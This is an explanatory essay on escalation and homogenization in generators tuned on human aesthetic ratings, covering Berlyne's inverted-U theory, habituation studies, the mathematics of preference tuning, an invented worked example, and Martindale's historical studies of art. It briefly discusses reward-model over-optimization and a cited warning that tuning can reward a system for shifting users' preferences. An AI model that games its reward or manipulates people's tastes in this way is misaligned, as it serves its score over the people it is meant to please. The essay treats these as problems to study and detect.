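# Escalation and homogenization in generators trained on human aesthetic ratings

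## Arousal, habituation and training on ratings

Many generators of images, music and text go through a stage of training on human taste. People rate outputs, rank them or pick the one they like better from a pair, and the developer adjusts the generator to produce more of what they favoured. These ratings, rankings and choices are called aesthetic preference data, and the adjustment is called preference tuning.

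In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people enjoy art partly because it excites them, and that the excitement fades with repetition. An audience used to one level of excitement should therefore want more, an idea that another psychologist, Colin Martindale, developed into a law of artistic change. If the same applies to a generator that keeps learning from its audience, its outputs should become more intense and stranger. Yet people usually complain that tuned generators produce bland work that is over-polished and much the same every time. Both could be true, because outputs can grow more extreme over time while varying little at any given moment.

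### Berlyne's curve and the effect of repetition

Berlyne's central term is arousal potential, the power of a stimulus to excite or engage. *Examining Complexity across Domains*, which compares scenes, paintings and music, sorts the sources of arousal potential into three groups. Most of it comes from novelty, complexity, surprise and ambiguity. Berlyne called these collative properties, and a viewer perceives them by comparing the stimulus with other things or its parts with each other. The second group is brightness, saturation and intensity, and the third is meaning, whether innate or learned. A painter can raise the arousal potential of a garden scene by crowding it with plants, intensifying the colours or adding a snake.

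On this theory, liking rises with arousal potential up to a middle level and then falls, because too little stimulation bores people and too much overwhelms them. This inverted-U curve is also called the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who proposed the same shape in the nineteenth century for simple sensations such as the brightness of a light.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus with repeated exposure. *Visual exploration in adults* (Gustafsson, Francoeur and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a form of learning, not fatigue in the eyes or muscles. For example, a song built on four chords might have one unexpected chord in the chorus. The chord jolts the listener at the first hearing, but by the twentieth the listener expects it, and the song's arousal potential has fallen even though its notes are the same. If the song started above the peak, too strange to enjoy,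 this fall brings it closer to the peak and the listener likes it more. If it started at the peak, the listener gets bored, and a composer needs a stranger chord to produce the original jolt again.

A large body of research seems to point the other way, showing that people come to like a stimulus more simply because they have met it before. This is called the mere exposure effect. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a founding experiment in which Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words up to 25 times each. People rated words they had seen five times or more as more positive than words they had seen twice, once or never. Later researchers found the same effect for sounds, smells and tastes. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* used melodies in a scale that no musical culture has, and across nine studies with 1,185 adults, people came to like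 the melodies they heard more often. If mere exposure were the only influence on liking, raters would keep rewarding a generator for more of the same.

Berlyne's two-factor account connects the two findings. Early repetition raises liking by making a stimulus easier to take in and less threatening, while growing boredom lowers it. With repeated exposure, liking therefore rises, peaks and then falls. Habituation increases liking at first, which is a common source of confusion. Simple stimuli should lose their appeal sooner because people learn them faster, as van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015) explain in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*.

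The rise and fall itself is well supported. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) summarises a meta-analysis of 81 articles and 268 exposure curves, which generally follow this pattern. The turning point varies a lot. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations reliably produce a mere exposure effect, and for some kinds of stimulus the effect reverses, especially at thirty or more. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, in streaming records. In *Ex2Vec* (2023), the probability of listening to tracks from new albums rose and then fell with exposure, while for classic rock it only fell, presumably because listeners had already grown to like the tracks years earlier.

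There is less support for the claim that people tire of simple things sooner. Song, Kwak and Kim (2021), in *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference*, repeatedly showed 21 people one painting, each time beside a new one, and asked which they preferred. People preferred the repeated painting among simple portraits and the new one among complex landscapes, roughly the opposite of what Berlyne expected. Among abstract paintings, they preferred the new one whether the paintings were simple or complex.

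These experiments also differ from ordinary use of a generator. They mostly repeat the same item, while a generator's user seldom sees the same picture twice but sees hundreds of new pictures that resemble each other. Gustafsson and colleagues tested a similar situation. They showed 46 adults families of fractals and of passion flowers, then asked for ratings from 0 to 9. Among images that people had already seen, those from moderately familiar families scored 5.9 and those from very familiar families 5.1, as the two-factor account predicts. Among new images, the familiarity of the family made no difference to ratings. People did look longer at an unfamiliar family after a long run of a familiar one, so their attention had shifted even though their ratings of new examples had not. The study was small and the exposures were short, so boredom with a style may take longer to set in. Still, the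 results give reason not to assume that people tire of a style as quickly as they tire of a song.

### How well the inverted U has held up

For music, the most cited tally comes from Chmiel and Schubert (2017). *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* reviewed 57 studies and judged 50 compatible with an inverted-U curve, five mixed and two incompatible. However, Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, cite the same review as finding the effect in only fifteen studies. The discrepancy seems to come from the word "segmented" in Chmiel and Schubert's description of their model. A study whose stimuli cover only part of the range can show just a rise or just a fall, and either fits a segment of an inverted U, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

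Gold and colleagues tried to design a stricter test. They used a statistical model of melody, trained on about 900 folk songs and chorales, to compute how surprising each note of a piece is, and chose excerpts of real music with a wide range of surprise. Forty-three listeners rated 55 excerpts, and liking peaked at intermediate levels of surprise. A second group of 27 showed the same pattern with 12 excerpts. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, found it again in two large samples of people choosing between melodies. The two teams disagree on a detail that matters to the theory, because Gold and colleagues found that listeners prefer more predictable notes when the melody as a whole is uncertain, while Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés found that they prefer bigger surprises.

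Whether the inverted U appears also depends on what the experimenter measures. In October 2026, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues reported in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* that they had tested 32 people and 12 budgerigars, who could trigger different sound sequences by standing on a mat or landing on a perch. Both species stayed longer with moderately complex sequences than with random or endlessly repeating ones. People stayed an average of 6.3 seconds a visit for the moderately complex sequences, 6.1 for the random ones and 5.5 for the repeating ones. When the same people later rated how much they liked the sequences, they rated the three types about equally. In *Berlyne Revisited*, people judged one set of musical excerpts on different scales. Their beauty ratings followed an inverted U, while pleasantness fell weakly with complexity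 and liking rose weakly. The wording of the question put to raters may therefore decide whether a generator tuned on their ratings moves toward more or less complexity.

The hump also depends on the listener's background. *4/4 and more, rhythmic complexity more strongly predicts groove in common meters* found it for rhythms in 4/4 time, which its listeners knew well, but not for rhythms in unusual metres.

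Averaging ratings can hide opposing preferences. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) had 30 people rate 144 computer-made patterns. The pooled ratings followed an inverted U, with liking highest at medium complexity. But when the researchers grouped participants by their ratings, 20 liked the patterns less as complexity rose and 10 liked them more, so the inverted U described neither group. A developer who pools ratings in the same way could end up with a generator that produces work of medium complexity, which few of the raters would have chosen.

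The curve describes fairly well how groups respond to music under controlled conditions, but it is a poor candidate for a law of individual taste. Escalating demand also requires the best-liked level of complexity to rise as people get used to what they have. Madison and Schiölde (2017) tested for this shift in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*. People heard each of 40 unfamiliar pieces, at four levels of complexity, 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose throughout, for the simplest pieces as well as the most complex. When Gold and colleagues played their 12 excerpts seven times in one sitting, liking fell at all levels of complexity, but the best-liked level stayed the same.

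The difference in spacing probably explains why one group of listeners came to like the music more and the other grew tired of it; Madison and Schiölde note that liking tends to drop when the repetitions fall within a single session. Neither experiment found the shift towards greater complexity on which escalation depends. Both repeated particular pieces for a month at most, so a slower shift in taste for whole styles remains possible, but this step is still the least well supported part of the theory.

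### How developers tune a generator

A developer first trains a base model on a huge collection of existing pictures, recordings or text until it can produce similar material. The base model reproduces the range of that collection, including the bad work. If a user asks for a picture of a fisherman, it may produce an oil painting, a stock photograph or a holiday snapshot with a thumb over the lens.

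Next the developer collects preference data by showing raters two outputs for the same request and asking them to pick one, many thousands of times. People cannot judge every output that training will generate, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores each output to predict how much people will like it. Training adjusts the scores until the output that people chose usually has the higher one. In the standard method, the gap between two outputs' scores determines the predicted odds that a rater picks each one. With a gap of zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either output, and with a gap of one, the rater has about a 73 per cent chance of picking the higher-scoring one.

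The generator then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Without a constraint, this process would favor any output that scores well, including bizarre ones that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned generator's probabilities move away from those of the base model. A heavier penalty keeps the generator closer to the base model but limits how far training can raise the score. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected outputs, or continue training on only the best-rated ones.

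A reward model of this kind scores each output separately, without accounting for what the rater has already seen, so the hundredth image of a misty mountain at sunset scores as high as the first.

### Escalation, homogenization and their look-alikes

A developer can collect preference data once and reuse it without change (frozen ratings), or collect it again after raters have seen the tuned generator's outputs (renewed ratings). If raters get bored of misty mountains in those outputs, only renewed ratings can reflect that boredom and so affect the generator.

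Escalation is the movement of a generator's average output towards higher arousal potential over successive rounds because raters have habituated. The definition includes the cause because the same movement can occur without habituation. Suppose raters mildly prefer warm light. The reward model scores warmer images higher, and after enough training the generator makes every scene orange. This is over-optimization, which means pushing a reward model's score so high that outputs exaggerate what it rewards and people stop finding them better. It can look like escalation because the pictures also become more saturated and intense.

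Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs, within one generator or across several. It often shows up as a house style, meaning the recognisable default look, sound or prose of a tuned generator.

Escalation is a rise in the average intensity of a generator's outputs over time, and homogenization is a lack of variety among its outputs at one time, so a generator can show both. For example, if pictures are scored for intensity from 1 to 10, a base model's pictures might range from 1 to 9 and average 5. After one round of tuning, they might all score between 6 and 7. As raters get used to each new level, the range could move to 7 to 8 after the next round, then 8 to 9. The pictures within each batch would be similar, while the average would rise from batch to batch. Homogenization could also occur without escalation if the scores narrowed to between 4 and 6 and stayed there.

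Raters who tire of a style may not want a more intense one. People who have seen too many glossy portraits, for example, may prefer grainy ones, plain ones or pencil sketches. Turnover is the replacement of a style its audience has tired of with a different style, whether or not the new one is more intense. A switch from glossy to grainy portraits would be good evidence that raters had tired of something, but it would be evidence of escalation only if the grainy portraits also scored higher on arousal potential.

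## What the theories predict when ratings are frozen and when they are renewed

Berlyne's theory is about people, but a generator's outputs also depend on how training uses people's ratings. For the standard method of preference tuning, the effect of ratings on outputs has an exact solution, so putting different theories of taste into the same calculation shows whether each would make the generator drift, narrow or do both.

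### How tuning changes the mix of outputs

Let p(y) be the probability that the base model answers a given request with a particular output y, such as one picture, and q(y) the probability that the tuned generator does. The reward r(y) is the reward model's score for that output. Training looks for the q with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from p. To get the penalty, the developer takes the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the tuned generator's outputs, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and multiplies it by a chosen number β (beta). The best possible q is

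q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power in brackets, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another does not improve the objective. This means r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) has to be the same for every output, and rearranging gives the formula. The formula is much older than generators. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

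Tuning narrows the outputs more as β falls. Suppose the base model produces two pictures equally often and their scores differ by one point. Raters pick the higher-scoring one at odds of about 2.7 to 1. If β is 1, the tuned generator produces the two pictures in the same ratio. If β is 0.25, the exponent is four times as large and the ratio becomes 55 to 1, so a picture that raters would pick in more than a quarter of comparisons almost disappears. As β approaches zero, the output narrows to the top-scoring picture, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows for image generators. If raters also favour typical-sounding text, tuning makes common text even more likely and narrows the outputs further.

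How much tuning narrows the outputs depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose the brightness of the base model's pictures follows a bell curve and the reward rises with brightness in a straight line. Tuning then raises the average brightness but leaves the spread unchanged. If the reward is an inverted U instead, tuning concentrates the outputs around its peak. Berlyne's curve is an inverted U, so it predicts some homogenization even if nobody gets bored.

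### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real generator. Each picture has a single feature, its intensity x. The base model's intensities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its pictures fall between −1 and 1. Raters who are used to intensity a like pictures one step stronger best, at a + 1, and the reward falls away on both sides:

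r(x) = −(x − a − 1)²/2

Tuning produces another bell curve, whose mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the raters' favourite intensity. The old mean's weight is one divided by the old variance, which is 1 in the first round. The favourite's weight is 1/β, which is 4 with β at 0.25. Raters start out used to the base model's average, so a is 0 and their favourite is 1. The first round therefore moves the mean to (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.80. The new variance is one divided by the sum of the weights, or 1/5, so the standard deviation is 0.45.

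Later rounds depend on which model the penalty uses as its anchor. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses a fixed base model in its theory, but notes that practical methods can instead anchor each round to the previous round's model. The table gives the mean intensity after each round, with the standard deviation in brackets. When ratings are renewed, raters adapt fully to the latest model's mean before they rate again.

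| Round | Frozen ratings, anchored to latest model | Renewed ratings, anchored to original base | Renewed ratings, anchored to latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (0.45) | 0.80 (0.45) | 0.80 (0.45) |
| 2 | 0.89 (0.33) | 1.44 (0.45) | 1.24 (0.33) |
| 3 | 0.92 (0.28) | 1.95 (0.45) | 1.55 (0.28) |
| 4 | 0.94 (0.24) | 2.36 (0.45) | 1.79 (0.24) |
| Eventually | 1 (0) | 4 (0.45) | no ceiling (0) |

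With frozen ratings, the pictures' mean intensity approaches the level that raters liked best at the start and their variety gradually disappears, which is homogenization without escalation. The pictures still become more intense than the base model's, so a rise in intensity after tuning does not by itself show that raters have habituated. If the developer also anchors each round of tuning to the original base model, every round repeats the first round's result.

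With renewed ratings and the original base model as anchor, the mean rises towards the raters' favourite intensity, which keeps rising too. This escalation stops at a mean of 4, where raters like 5 best and the base model's pull towards 0 exactly balances theirs towards 5. The ceiling equals 1/β, so halving the penalty would double it. At the ceiling, the average picture is one step short of what raters like best, exactly as it was before any tuning, so they like a typical picture no more than they did then. The outputs narrow in the first round and stay equally narrow while the mean climbs.

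Anchoring to the latest model removes the ceiling on escalation, because nothing pulls the generator back towards the original base. But escalation soon slows. By the tenth round the mean is 2.60, compared with 3.57 when the base is the anchor, and it passes 4 only in round 43. Homogenization causes the slowdown. Tuning makes the model produce more of what it already produces occasionally, and a model with little variety produces few unusually intense pictures to build on.

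In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tuned a small language model for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. When they started each round from the latest model, its outputs became less varied, and this kept it from recovering from earlier mistakes. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, though it limited how far tuning could go.

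### Other assumptions about taste

The example assumes that people want a step beyond what they are used to. Under the mere exposure effect, they would instead most like what they are used to, at x = a. The mean would then stay at 0 and the outputs would only narrow. If an accident had already moved the mean to 0.80, anchoring to the base would gradually bring it back to 0, while anchoring to the latest model would leave it at 0.80 permanently.

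Some evidence from readers favours this second assumption. *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online* (2019) measured how much each of more than half a million fan fiction works differed from others about the same fictional world. The least novel works were the most popular, and popularity fell steadily as novelty rose, except for a few very novel works that became hits. People who seek out fan fiction may be unusually keen on the familiar, but ratings from an audience like this would do little to reward escalation in a generator.

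Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned several such theories into rules for simulating users of recommendation systems. Under their mere exposure rule, each item moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards it. Under another rule, taste moves towards items that turn out better than the person's baseline and away from worse ones. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that the rules fit real users. A developer would need to know which rule applies before predicting the direction of drift.

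How far people adapt also matters. Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025), in *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*, showed people faces with altered lips and then had them rate faces with seven different lip sizes. After people looked at lips enlarged by two steps, the size they found most attractive rose by 0.42 of a step on the same face and by 0.15 on other faces. The researchers suggest that exposure could start a cycle in which only ever larger lips look attractive. But the preferred size moved only part of the way towards the lips people had seen, and that shift would not by itself make anyone prefer lips larger than those.

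If raters' level in the worked example settled about a fifth of the way from 0 to the latest model's mean, roughly the proportion for the same face, that mean would level off at 0.95 with the base as the anchor and at 1.25 with the latest model as the anchor. If raters instead moved a fifth of the remaining distance each round, they would eventually adapt fully, and the generator would still reach the ceiling of 4, but later.

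New raters can stop escalation altogether. If the developer hires people each round who have never seen the generator's pictures, *a* returns to 0 and the results match those for frozen ratings, even though the ratings are new. Escalation requires either that the same people keep rating or that new raters are already used to such pictures from seeing them elsewhere.

Finally, raters may habituate to a style rather than to a level of intensity. Habituation is usually specific to the stimulus, so people respond again when something different appears. In the mathematical model in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, the further a new stimulus is from the familiar one, in any direction, the more the response recovers.

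*Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (Das Sarma, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2010) models the effects of this kind of boredom. In the model, an item's value is its fixed appeal minus a boredom that builds up with use and fades with rest. For example, soda starts at 10 but quickly becomes boring, while water stays at 1. A person who always picks whichever is better at the moment drinks soda until it is hardly better than water, and gets an average value of about 1. Alternating the two gives an average of about 3, because boredom with soda has time to fade between drinks.

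If the items are styles, the theory predicts turnover, with old styles returning after a rest and no lasting trend in intensity. A developer who always tunes towards the latest ratings is like the person who drinks soda until it stops being enjoyable, and might please people more by resting a style before they tire of it. Old styles can return only if the generator can still produce them, because in the tuning formula an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. For example, tuning cannot bring back pencil sketches if the generator has lost the ability to draw in pencil.

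### Repeated retraining on preferred outputs

Tuning on people's choices can also happen without a reward model. Some image generators offer several versions of a picture, users pick one to enlarge, and developers train later models on datasets that include the picked images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved where this loop leads in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, the model produces K candidates, a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(r) and rescales them. After t rounds, the result is the same as tuning the original model once with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking are equivalent to tuning once with β = 0.1.

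The theorem states that the model converges to the original model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. The proof tracks the average of exp(r). Each round raises it by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The average can keep rising only while rewards vary, and it cannot pass exp(r*), so the variance has to shrink to zero. What disappears is variety in reward. If a thousand different pictures tied exactly for the highest score, all of them would survive in their original proportions.

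The proof needs several assumptions:

- The reward is the same function in every round, so nobody gets bored and nobody's taste changes.
- The reward has an upper limit, and the original model produces outputs at that limit with some positive probability.
- Each new model learns the distribution of picks perfectly.
- Each new model trains only on the picks, with no real data mixed in.

New choices alone do not produce escalation. People in this setup choose again every round, but their taste stays fixed, so the model behaves as it would under frozen ratings.

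Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with a generator trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using an image classifier to simulate the picks. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever object it saw. This reward was not designed to favour any kind of object, but the proportions still became increasingly unequal. When they mixed in real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

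Later work relaxes the assumption of a single fixed taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that variety can survive when the people who pick have several different preferences, as in the experiment where some people liked complex patterns and others disliked them. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the model's owner filters the outputs before the public chooses among them. It proves that no such process can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and produce a result that doesn't depend on the starting point.

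*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) models preferences that change along with the generator. After each round, simulated users' preferences shift towards the model's average output, much as the mere-exposure effect would predict. If the model trains only on the outputs users pick, any output with a large enough initial lead comes to dominate, and users' preferences settle on it too. If every round includes enough real data, the system reaches the same mixed state wherever it began. In one experiment, planes rose from about 10 per cent of pictures to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds when users initially preferred planes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats.

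We can learn less about changing taste from the experiment than from the theorem, because preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way each round and selection caused most of the effect. When the researchers made preferences move 30 per cent of the way, planes took over more slowly, since users first drifted towards the model's even mixture of objects. Such a takeover is hard to spot from ratings, because users come to like what the model produces. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns of a related problem, where methods that assume fixed preferences reward a system for changing them in ways people may not want.

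### Telling habituation from over-optimization

Over-optimization can produce a similar climb in the worked example. Suppose that raters' tastes don't change and they still like an intensity of 1 best, but the reward model has learned only that stronger pictures usually win, so it gives a picture of intensity x a score of 0.2x. With these scores frozen and each round anchored to the latest model, the mean intensities are 0.80, 1.60, 2.40 and 3.20, a faster climb than under habituation.

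Renewed ratings should help to correct such an error, because raters see the overdone pictures and can reject them. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, which held taste fixed, the gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated raters' judgments shrank over successive rounds, although some over-optimization remained after the fourth. However, Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining a reward model on outputs that exploit its errors can reinforce those errors, especially if the model is too simple to represent what people like. Drift that continues under renewed ratings could therefore come from reward-model errors rather than habituation.

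Better evidence would come from the raters themselves. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, list ten marks of habituation, drawn mostly from laboratory experiments, and explain how some of them rule out rival causes such as a full stomach. Applied to a generator, these marks and the calculations above suggest the following checks:

- Show the same pairs of milder and stronger pictures to people who have used the generator for months and to people who have never seen its outputs. If habituation drives the drift, the experienced group picks the stronger picture more often, and heavy users do so most of all. Over-optimization predicts no such difference.
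- Have experienced raters take a long break and then repeat the comparison. Habituation usually fades with rest, so their choices should move back towards milder pictures. A break does nothing to repair a reward model.
- Keep training on the old ratings. Drift due to habituation should level off near what raters liked when they gave those ratings, while over-optimization can continue for as long as more exaggerated outputs score higher.
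- Compare the reward model's scores with blind choices between old and new outputs by the current raters. If the scores keep rising but these raters do not prefer the new outputs, the cause is over-optimization. If raters who are used to the generator do prefer them and newcomers do not, habituation is the better explanation.
- Check which features are changing. Escalation requires a rise in arousal potential, while over-optimization can exaggerate anything the reward model scores highly, including smoothness and simplicity.
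- Offer tired raters a different style that is no more intense. If it pleases them as much as a stronger version of the old style, they have habituated to the style, and the theory predicts turnover.

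## Art made for an audience that tires: Martindale's studies of poetry and painting

People may tire of a whole style too slowly for a month-long experiment to show it, but records of poetry and painting go back centuries. Martindale (1986) used them in *Aesthetic Evolution* to argue that boredom steadily pushes art towards higher arousal potential, and he extended the argument in a 1990 book, *The Clockwork Muse*. His work is still the main historical evidence for escalation.

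### Why art should grow stranger

Artists face many pressures, including money, politics, religion and the tastes of patrons. Martindale argued that these push in different directions at different times and cancel out over the centuries, while habituation always pushes in the same direction. Later poems therefore need more arousal potential than earlier ones to hold readers' interest.

Artists can make their work bigger or louder only up to a point, since the size of a painting has practical limits. Meaning is limited too, because once every painter is painting the crucifixion, nobody can choose a weightier subject. Novelty, complexity and ambiguity can increase further, so Martindale looked for the increase there.

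Martindale expected art to change in small steps, since audiences dislike work that overshoots the peak of the inverted-U curve. He also cited an effect from animal training called peak shift. An animal rewarded for responding to a 200 Hz tone but not to a 100 Hz tone later responds most to a tone of about 220 Hz. Similarly, people who like bright paintings and dislike pale ones might like slightly brighter paintings even more.

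Critics of earlier boredom theories had objected that a new generation of readers has not been bored by the old poems. Martindale answered that new readers join an audience gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 1 January 1650 was still reading it on 2 January, and the few newcomers had to catch up with the majority. In the worked example above, new raters stopped the escalation, so Martindale's answer depends on newcomers taking on the majority's taste. They might do this either by reading a lot of recent poetry and tiring of it or just by copying what experienced readers admire.

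The theory also covers how artists find new ideas. Martindale distinguished secondary process thinking, which is logical and realistic, from primary process thinking, which is dreamlike and freely associative. He took the terms from psychoanalysis but used them only as labels. The first poets in a new style can use the obvious comparisons, but their successors have to look for more remote ones. That takes more primary process thinking, which shows in the words they choose, so primary process content should rise over the life of a style.

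Eventually it becomes easier to change the rules than to dream more deeply, and a new style begins. Poets may admit new subjects, as Wordsworth did when he wrote about a man who gathers leeches, or drop an old restriction. Nineteenth-century French poets accepted that "like" had to join things that were alike in some way. Poets abandoned this rule around 1900, and Paul Éluard could then write that the earth is blue like an orange. The line is startling but doesn't require much dreaming, because "blue" easily brings "orange" to mind. Primary process content should fall when a style changes and then climb again, while arousal potential rises throughout.

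### Poems, paintings and musical themes

To study British poetry, Martindale divided the years 1490 to 1949 into 23 periods. He usually picked five poets born in each period, choosing those with the most pages in the Oxford anthologies, for a total of 109. He took eight lines from each of 50 random pages of each poet's work, about 3,000 words in all, and analysed them by computer.

His measure of arousal potential, the Composite Variability Index, gives equal weight to seven statistics:

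- the average length of words
- the percentage of words that occur only once in the sample
- the intensity of the words' meanings
- the number of associations the words have, as a sign of ambiguity
- the variation in word frequency, in word length and in phrase length (three separate statistics)

The index rose in a straight line across the 23 periods, with no sign of speeding up among modern poets. Martindale's test statistics imply that this linear trend accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation among the 109 poets, a very large effect for a study of this kind. To check whether English in general had changed in the same way, he ran the analysis on the *Annual Register*, a yearly prose account of world events, for 1770 to 1970 and found no trend.

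To measure primary process content, Martindale counted words from a dictionary of 3,647 entries. According to textanalysis.info's *RID Regressive Imagery Dictionary*, its categories include touch, chaos, fire and depth, which he treated as dreamlike, and abstract thought, restraint and order, which he treated as the opposite. Some evidence supports this measure. Scores were higher in texts that a person wrote under the influence of psilocybin than in texts from before or after, and higher in stories told by younger children than by older ones.

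In the poems, primary process content rose overall but dipped about every 80 years, around the start of recognised styles such as the Neoclassical and the Romantic. In the book, Martindale attributes 70 per cent of the variation between periods to the upward trend and 30 per cent to oscillation around it, as quoted in Galanter's *The Evolution of Style and Gigantism in New Media Art* (2011).

The effect was much weaker in painting. Martindale chose one picture by each of 80 eminent Italian painters born between 1330 and 1729 and had 51 people with no art training rate them on 24 scales. He combined scales such as "complex", "tense" and "disordered" into a measure of arousal potential, and scales such as "unnatural" and "otherworldly" into a measure of primary process content. Arousal potential rose over the four centuries. But by the same calculation as for the poems, the trend accounts for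 only about 6 per cent of the variation among paintings, so it would hardly help a viewer tell an early picture from a late one.

Martindale and a colleague also collected 252 themes by classical composers from four countries. Arousal potential rose steadily in Britain and Germany and almost steadily in France, while in Italy it rose and then fell.

Martindale's posthumous chapter, *The laws governing the history of poetry*, enlarges the poetry sample to 170 British poets born between 1290 and 1949 and reports support for all of his predictions.

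### Problems with the statistics and the measures

The evidence for regular cycles is the weakest part of Martindale's case. *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together* (2010), a blog post by a teacher of statistics, re-examines the book's analysis of Beethoven. Martindale had estimated the primary process content of Beethoven's music for each year, smoothed the figures with a two-year moving average, and fitted a curve with cycles that explained 50 per cent of the variation. The critic repeated the procedure 1,000 times with random numbers. The fitted curves typically explained 43 per cent of the variation, and in 28 per cent of the runs they explained more than Martindale's curve had. Statisticians have known since the early twentieth century that averaging neighbouring values makes random numbers rise and fall in what look like cycles.

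The poetry study avoids this problem because Martindale compared separate 20-year periods without smoothing them. But that left him only 23 averages to find a cycle in, and his theory leaves open how long a cycle should last. He predicted each period's primary process content from the content two periods earlier in British poetry, one and three periods earlier in Italian painting, and in all five preceding periods in French music. This freedom to choose which earlier periods to use makes a good fit easier to get.

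Martindale also had some freedom in deciding what counted as a new style. The pseudonymous reviewer Bad Horse (2015) points out in *The Clockwork Muse, by Colin Martindale 1990* that Martindale counted Mannerist painting as part of the Renaissance after his data showed no dip between them. In his music study, he counted Mannerism as a separate style.

Bad Horse also objects to a passage in the book where Martindale averages 150 samples into 15 groups, which raises the correlation with time from 0.14 to 0.66. Averaging is a legitimate way to test whether the average moved, but the higher correlation is weak evidence about individual works. Time explains about 2 per cent of the differences between the samples and 44 per cent of those between the group averages.

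The case for escalation depends more on the long rise in arousal potential than on the cycles. The rise in British poetry is too large to dismiss as noise, but its cause is less clear. The *Annual Register* comparison starts in 1770, so it can't show how much English in general changed during the first two and a half centuries of the poetry sample. Word length and rare words are also only indirect evidence of how exciting a poem was to its first readers.

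The index can also rise for different reasons in different periods. Neoclassical poets called for order and balance, and in their poems words became less intense and phrase length varied less. The index still rose because words got longer and more of them appeared only once. Martindale concluded that these poets were pursuing disorder in other ways, but a sceptic could argue that adding seven statistics together hides a real move towards simplicity.

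The painting study has a different weakness, because modern viewers supplied the ratings. We do not know whether a fourteenth-century Florentine would have found the same pictures tense or unnatural. *A Dance to the Music of Time* reports that ballet dancers' postures became steadily more vertical over the period studied and that modern viewers prefer the vertical ones, but we also do not know whether audiences at the start of the period would have preferred them.

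### Other reasons for art to change

Martindale inferred that audiences were bored from the rising trend, without measuring their boredom. He argued that only a constant pressure could produce such a trend, and that the need for novelty is the only constant pressure. But his paper contains two others. One is that people expect an artist to make something new and hardly regard a copyist as an artist, which would push poets to differ from their predecessors even if readers never tired. The other is peak shift, which could make paintings brighter and brighter because people like bright ones better than pale ones.

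Art can also become more complex because artists have more to work with. In a chapter on the evolution of novels and films, Sobchuk treats the accumulation of innovations and selection by audiences as separate mechanisms. In *Compression ensembles quantify aesthetic complexity and the evolution of visual art*, Karjus, Canet Solà and colleagues (2022) mention cheaper blue pigments and colour photography among the things that changed what painters did.

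Competition for status is another possible explanation. In *Response* (2007), Martindale argued that high art has essentially nothing to do with society. He had compared the content of British poetry with hundreds of social and economic series and found fewer significant correlations than chance alone would produce. This is good evidence that wars and slumps did not influence poetry, but weak evidence against rivalry among poets, because a pressure present in every period would not correlate with conditions that come and go. *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* makes the related objection that without other people around, nobody would need to be distinctive, and someone in Robinson Crusoe's position would probably prefer keepsakes to challenging art.

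Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner (2019), in *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition*, tested social explanations for changes in style on almost eight million music albums, describing each of 422 styles by its typical instruments. Only folk music showed any sign of elites dropping a style once ordinary people copied it, as one old theory predicts. Styles that were gaining popularity quickly differed more from the dominant ones than randomly chosen unpopular styles did, which is evidence against the theory that the next popular style is a matter of chance. The researchers conclude that outsiders win followers by opposing the dominant styles.

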